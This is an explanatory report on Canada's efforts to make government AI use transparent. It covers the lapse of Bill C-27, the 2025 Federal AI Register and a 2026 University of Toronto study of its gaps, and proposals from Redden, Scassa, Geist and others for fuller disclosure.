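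They disagreed more directly about who should be in charge. Hadfield wanted the minister to appoint the AI and data commissioner, because the job would involve political trade-offs between safety and innovation, and she expected an independent commissioner to focus too much on harms. Redden and her co-authors wanted an independent regulator. Brandusescu and Sieber point out that the minister's department also had the job of promoting the AI industry, which is a reason to prefer independence. Another reason is that the Australian government was slow to stop Robodebt.

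### What happened to the bill

Parliament had not settled the argument when the government had it prorogued on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ends a session and any unfinished bills, so Bill C-27 died along with 25 others. Brandusescu and Sieber blame its failure on its omissions, which drew so much criticism that the bill was still under review when the session ended. The Safety Institute did not depend on the bill and had opened two months earlier, but the commissioner was left with no act to enforce.

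Redden and McKelvey had asked for a better bill, but none passed. Businesses avoided the duties that AIDA would have created, and government uses of AI remained under the Directive, as they would have if the bill had passed unchanged. In May 2025 OpenMedia's *Civil society calls for overhaul of Canada’s approach to digital policy* (2025) announced a joint letter from 14 organisations and experts, asking the new government to stop packing digital laws into large bills like C-27. A public register did not require a new law, and ministers published one in November 2025, as the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced.

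## Canada's official register and its critics, 2025 to 2026

On 28 November 2025 the Canadian government published its own list, the Federal AI Register, with 409 entries from 42 federal institutions. The entries ranged from early research to tools that staff already used every day.

That September, in Global News' *Federal government planning public registry for its new AI projects*, Kara Beckles of the Treasury Board said the government itself had no "full and complete list" of how it was using AI. She wanted one for the government's own use as well as the public's, though it would not record every email an analyst wrote with Microsoft's Copilot. In its launch announcement, the Government of Canada said the register would show Canadians where and how federal bodies use AI, and would help departments plan, work more efficiently and avoid duplicating one another's projects.

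These aims require different information. A manager looking for a translation tool to borrow needs to know what it can do and who sells it, while someone waiting for a visa needs to know which facts about them the software uses and who checks the result.

Global News mentioned Redden's database as an earlier attempt to collect the information, but did not report that it had led to the official register. The government had promised a register in its AI strategy for the public service and again in its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. That plan's first step was to study good practice from other jurisdictions, researchers and organisations. Officials may well have looked at the TAG Register then, but there is no public evidence that it influenced them.

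The official register answered some questions that agencies had avoided, such as whether the Canada Border Services Agency was still working on software to spot guns in the mail. According to BetaKit's *Here are the 400+ ways Canada's government is currently using AI*, the register shows the agency testing a tool from the Israeli company SeeTrue that scans packages for guns.

The register leaves out AI built into low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and readers can't tell whether those without entries have no AI or haven't reported it. The government called this first release a "minimum viable product", a rough version built from existing data so people could suggest improvements.

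### One entry compared with Redden's requests

Redden does not seem to have commented publicly on the Federal AI Register since its launch. She set out her views on what a register should contain mainly in an April 2024 article with McKelvey for The Conversation.

The oldest system in the register is Fuzzy Search, also called SSAName3, which the border agency has used since 1994 to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It finds and ranks near matches as well as exact ones, so a search for Katherine Macdonald would also find Catherine McDonald. Das and colleagues found that it uses 28 personal information banks, more than any other system in the register. Each bank is a collection of records that officials can search by a person's name or number.

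| Request | What the register provides for Fuzzy Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A description of its purpose, flagging high-risk travellers and goods | Met |
| Datasets | The personal information banks, but otherwise only "multiple different datasets" | Partly met |
| Variables | No field for the facts that raise or lower a match's rank | Missing |
| Audit results | No field | Missing |
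| Procurement and company processes | Fields for the developer and vendor, but none for the contract or the vendor's methods | Partly met |
| Regular upkeep | A government promise of regular updates | Partly met |
| An independent keeper | None, since the Treasury Board Secretariat runs the register | Missing |

The requests for datasets, variables and audit results came from other advocates. Redden and McKelvey also want agencies to answer citizens' questions, which agencies can't do through a register entry.

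Suppose border officers stop a woman on every trip because her name resembles a smuggler's. She could learn from the register that the software, Fuzzy Search, exists, but not whether it had flagged her, how close a match has to be, or how to get a mistake corrected. Even so, that is more than most people British councils were scoring in 2018 could easily find out. The register has a field for whether a system's users are told about it, but the users of Fuzzy Search are presumably border officers, not travellers.

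The entry is still valuable. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making exempts older systems, so it probably doesn't cover Fuzzy Search. Without the register, a traveller looking through the published Algorithmic Impact Assessments (AIAs) would probably never have found it.

The government promised in its open-government plan to provide information on how agencies had trained each AI model, how they checked its quality and what they had done about bias, but the first version of the register has no fields for any of these. Arvind Gupta, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who sat on the government's AI Strategy Task Force, told BetaKit that many of the tools looked fairly straightforward, but that it was hard to tell whether agencies were following best practice without knowing more about how they had trained and tested the tools.

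### What the 2026 study found

Dipto Das, Christelle Tessono, Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed and Shion Guha of the University of Toronto carried out the first detailed study of the register. They analysed all 409 entries using a framework called ADMAPS, short for "algorithmic decision-making adapted for the public sector". Researchers using it examine the algorithm, the bureaucracy around it and the discretion that staff exercise.

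The team first counted what it could, such as each system's users, developer and stage of development. Das then read the descriptions and labelled recurring themes, and all four authors revised the labels together until they agreed. They also treated missing information as a finding, recording, for example, when an entry for a working system never mentioned that the system could make mistakes.

Das and colleagues found that 86.3% of the systems in the register were for government employees, and only a small share were for the public or for both. In their summary, they describe the employee systems as deployed internally for efficiency. "Deployed" is too strong, because 44% of all the registered systems were still in development and 39% were in production.

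The 86% figure also includes systems that affect the public. Border officers use Fuzzy Search, for example, but its results affect travellers. Officials use the Employment Insurance workload system to identify claims that a recalculation wouldn't change. According to the Government of Canada, a recalculation can reveal that a claimant has been underpaid. If the software wrongly predicted no change and nobody checked, that person could lose money. The share of systems that affect people outside government would be more useful, but the study doesn't give it.

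The register lists 21.4% of systems as using personal information. Another 24.4% of entries don't specify their data practices, so the true share may be higher.

The authors call the register's omissions "bureaucratic silences". Many of these concern what staff do with a system's output. The entries generally describe trained people as making the final decisions, but the one for Fuzzy Search does not explain how officers review its flags. Officers might be free to ignore a flag, or a flag might require a search, in which case the software is in effect choosing whom to search. The entries also rarely describe how agencies train staff to recognise a system's mistakes.

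Das and colleagues found that the entries treat uncertainty in three ways. Some openly describe a system as an experiment, as with the legal research tools that the government was comparing with ordinary methods. Others make a system sound settled. According to its entry, the software that checks identity documents for Social Insurance Number applications works "when certain criteria are met", but the entry doesn't discuss how a poor photograph or a new kind of forgery might cause errors. A third group doesn't mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as summarising documents, where errors are likely.

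An applicant who searched the register for "Chinook" would find nothing. The immigration department has used this well-known tool to process applications for temporary visas and for study and work permits, and critics have raised concerns about it for years. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the government had left it out or listed it under another name. Immigration lawyers have set up their own monitoring group, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*. One of the group's founders said clients were shocked to hear how much could depend on entries in a form, such as their age, marital status or nationality.

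The researchers did not measure how often they would label entries the same way when working separately, and they give few counts for the omissions they describe. They also studied only descriptions of the systems. The border agency may train its officers well without mentioning it in the register. The study is therefore good evidence that readers can't judge human oversight from the entries, but not that the oversight is poor.

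Das and colleagues warn that without a change in design, registers could become a "performative compliance exercise" that offers "visibility without contestability". Agencies would disclose their systems, but the people affected would be no better able to challenge decisions.

### What this means for Redden's argument

The missing information on discretion and uncertainty supports Redden's view that a register is not enough to hold agencies to account. She and McKelvey described their own register as only "a start", and her 2022 study of cancelled systems also called for agencies to prove that a system was safe and effective before using it.

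The warning raises a problem that Redden has not fully answered. A government with a register can point to it when campaigners ask for something more difficult, such as independent audits or a right to an explanation. A weak register might then be worse than none, because it would take pressure off ministers. Das and colleagues present this as a risk but do not show that it has happened in Canada.

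On balance, the register has still helped people who want more disclosure, though it does little for someone with a complaint about a particular decision. Redden's team spent two years compiling the TAG Register, while Das and colleagues could download 409 entries from the official register, most with a stated status, and spend their time on what was missing. It is also much easier to ask the immigration department about Chinook when an official list omits it.

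### Proposals for a better version

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, is more positive about the project. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, she calls a federal register an important commitment and treats the first version as a draft. This fairly answers some of the criticism, since the government never presented that version as finished.

Redden wants a searchable website for the general public, because the current data files suit researchers better than someone with a question about one tool. Each entry should link to the system's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and to any public assessment of its effects on privacy or on different groups of people. If an assessment isn't public, the entry could at least show whether the department did one and when it was last updated. The government has already published a 20-page AIA for the Employment Insurance system,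 so a link would give readers far more detail with almost no extra work.

Scassa also suggests recording whether a human oversees the system, and at what stage. Entries could list the particular facts a system relies on, as the Dutch register does, and direct readers to evidence about whether it has reduced backlogs, saved money or caused complaints. For Fuzzy Search, these additions would fill the gaps on variables and audits, as well as some of the gaps that Das and colleagues found. The register would still lack Redden's independent keeper, and the woman at the border still could not learn from it whether the software had flagged her.

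A longer form takes longer to fill in, and Scassa warns against overloading the register. She also thinks departments need a sensible rule for when to report generative AI. An official who occasionally uses it to summarise background reading might not have to report it, but a tribunal that routinely uses it to summarise evidence should. This is clearer than Redden and McKelvey's article, which does not say how minor a use must be before an agency can leave it out.

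Scassa accepts that some cybersecurity and national security systems should stay off the list. She is more reluctant to exempt the police, because the public has a strong interest in knowing about facial recognition and software that predicts crime. The Dutch register has 13 entries related to policing, including both kinds, so police systems can evidently be listed. Redden's proposal that the public should be able to declare no-go areas also depends on disclosure, since people can't reject a police technology they don't know about.

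The Government of Canada's consultation on the register closed on 31 March 2026. In June the government said it would publish a summary of the responses that fall. By early December neither the summary nor a revised register seems to have appeared, so it is too soon to say whether ministers will accept any of these ideas.

### Britain's mandatory standard

Britain requires central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Scassa recommends the British register as a model of presentation because it gives the same kinds of information for each tool.

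The requirement is government policy, not law. A mandatory standard should produce fuller records than a voluntary one, but only if someone checks. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Harder, better, faster, stronger* concluded that nobody had a systematic understanding of where Britain's public sector was using AI, even within central government, or of whether the tools improved results. That general judgement doesn't show how many departments obey the standard. Nor does the number of published records, unless someone also knows how many tools departments should have recorded. An independent keeper could compare departments' records with their contracts and ask about any missing tools. This is a good argument for having one, though Redden and McKelvey did not make it.

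Public Law Project, the charity that helped Redden's team with the TAG Register, wants British public authorities to tell people when a tool has helped make a decision about them, even if an official made the final choice. Its paper *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024) proposes that the notice come with the decision and explain how and why the authority reached it, so nobody would have to ask. For the woman at the border, this notice would be much more useful than a better register entry. It would also be harder to provide, because telling travellers why software flagged them could help smugglers avoid being flagged.

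### From government registers to wider AI rules

Redden and McKelvey wanted registers to cover businesses as well as government. Ministers took up some of the same questions in *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), a consultation by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada that ran from July to September. The department asked how people could know when they were dealing with AI or AI-generated content, and how to improve information about what AI systems can do. The consultation also covered tracking serious incidents and the activity of AI agents, which are systems that take actions themselves to carry out tasks.

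Redden does not seem to have responded publicly to the consultation, so applying her ideas to it is inference. They fit incident tracking well. The *Data Harm Record* and the study of cancelled systems depended heavily on cases that journalists, courts or campaigners had already noticed. If organisations had to report serious incidents, researchers would hear about some of the cases those groups missed. They would still need a register to interpret the total, because ten wrongful rejections by hiring software would suggest a higher error rate if 20 employers used it than if 20,000 did.

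AI agents are harder to document in a register. An entry can explain what the government bought an agent to do, but the agent may take different steps for each person. Suppose an agent handling benefit renewals misreads a claimant's payslip, requests more data from another department's system and then stops the payments. The claimant would need a record of those steps to find the mistake. Redden's principle that people should be able to see the basis of a decision and challenge it would support keeping such a record, though she developed it for simpler systems. Scassa expects the federal register will need some way to document agents.

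Others worry about requiring too much disclosure. The Canadian Bar Association's *Advancing AI transparency* recommends rules in proportion to risk instead of labels on every use of AI. Redden could accept much of this, since her main examples are decisions about benefits, policing and children, where mistakes can do serious harm. The disagreement would be over who assesses the risk, since departments do it themselves under the Directive and Redden wants more outside scrutiny.

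In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) told the consultation that any AI regulation should start with transparency. His proposed act would make AI companies publish their safety policies, including when they escalate a concern about a user. It would also require transparency about the works in AI training data, and annual reports on government and police demands for user data. He and Redden both put disclosure first, but his three main proposals do not include a list of the systems government uses to make decisions.

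The government had already introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026 to replace Canada's 25-year-old privacy law for the private sector. According to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), the bill would give people rights against automated decision-making and allow fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of a company's global revenue. Geist thinks it is unlikely to make such decisions more transparent before 2030. In *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, Geist (2026) reported that privacy reform was still under debate in late October. Because the bill covers companies, it would help someone turned down by a bank's software, but not a traveller flagged by the border agency's software.
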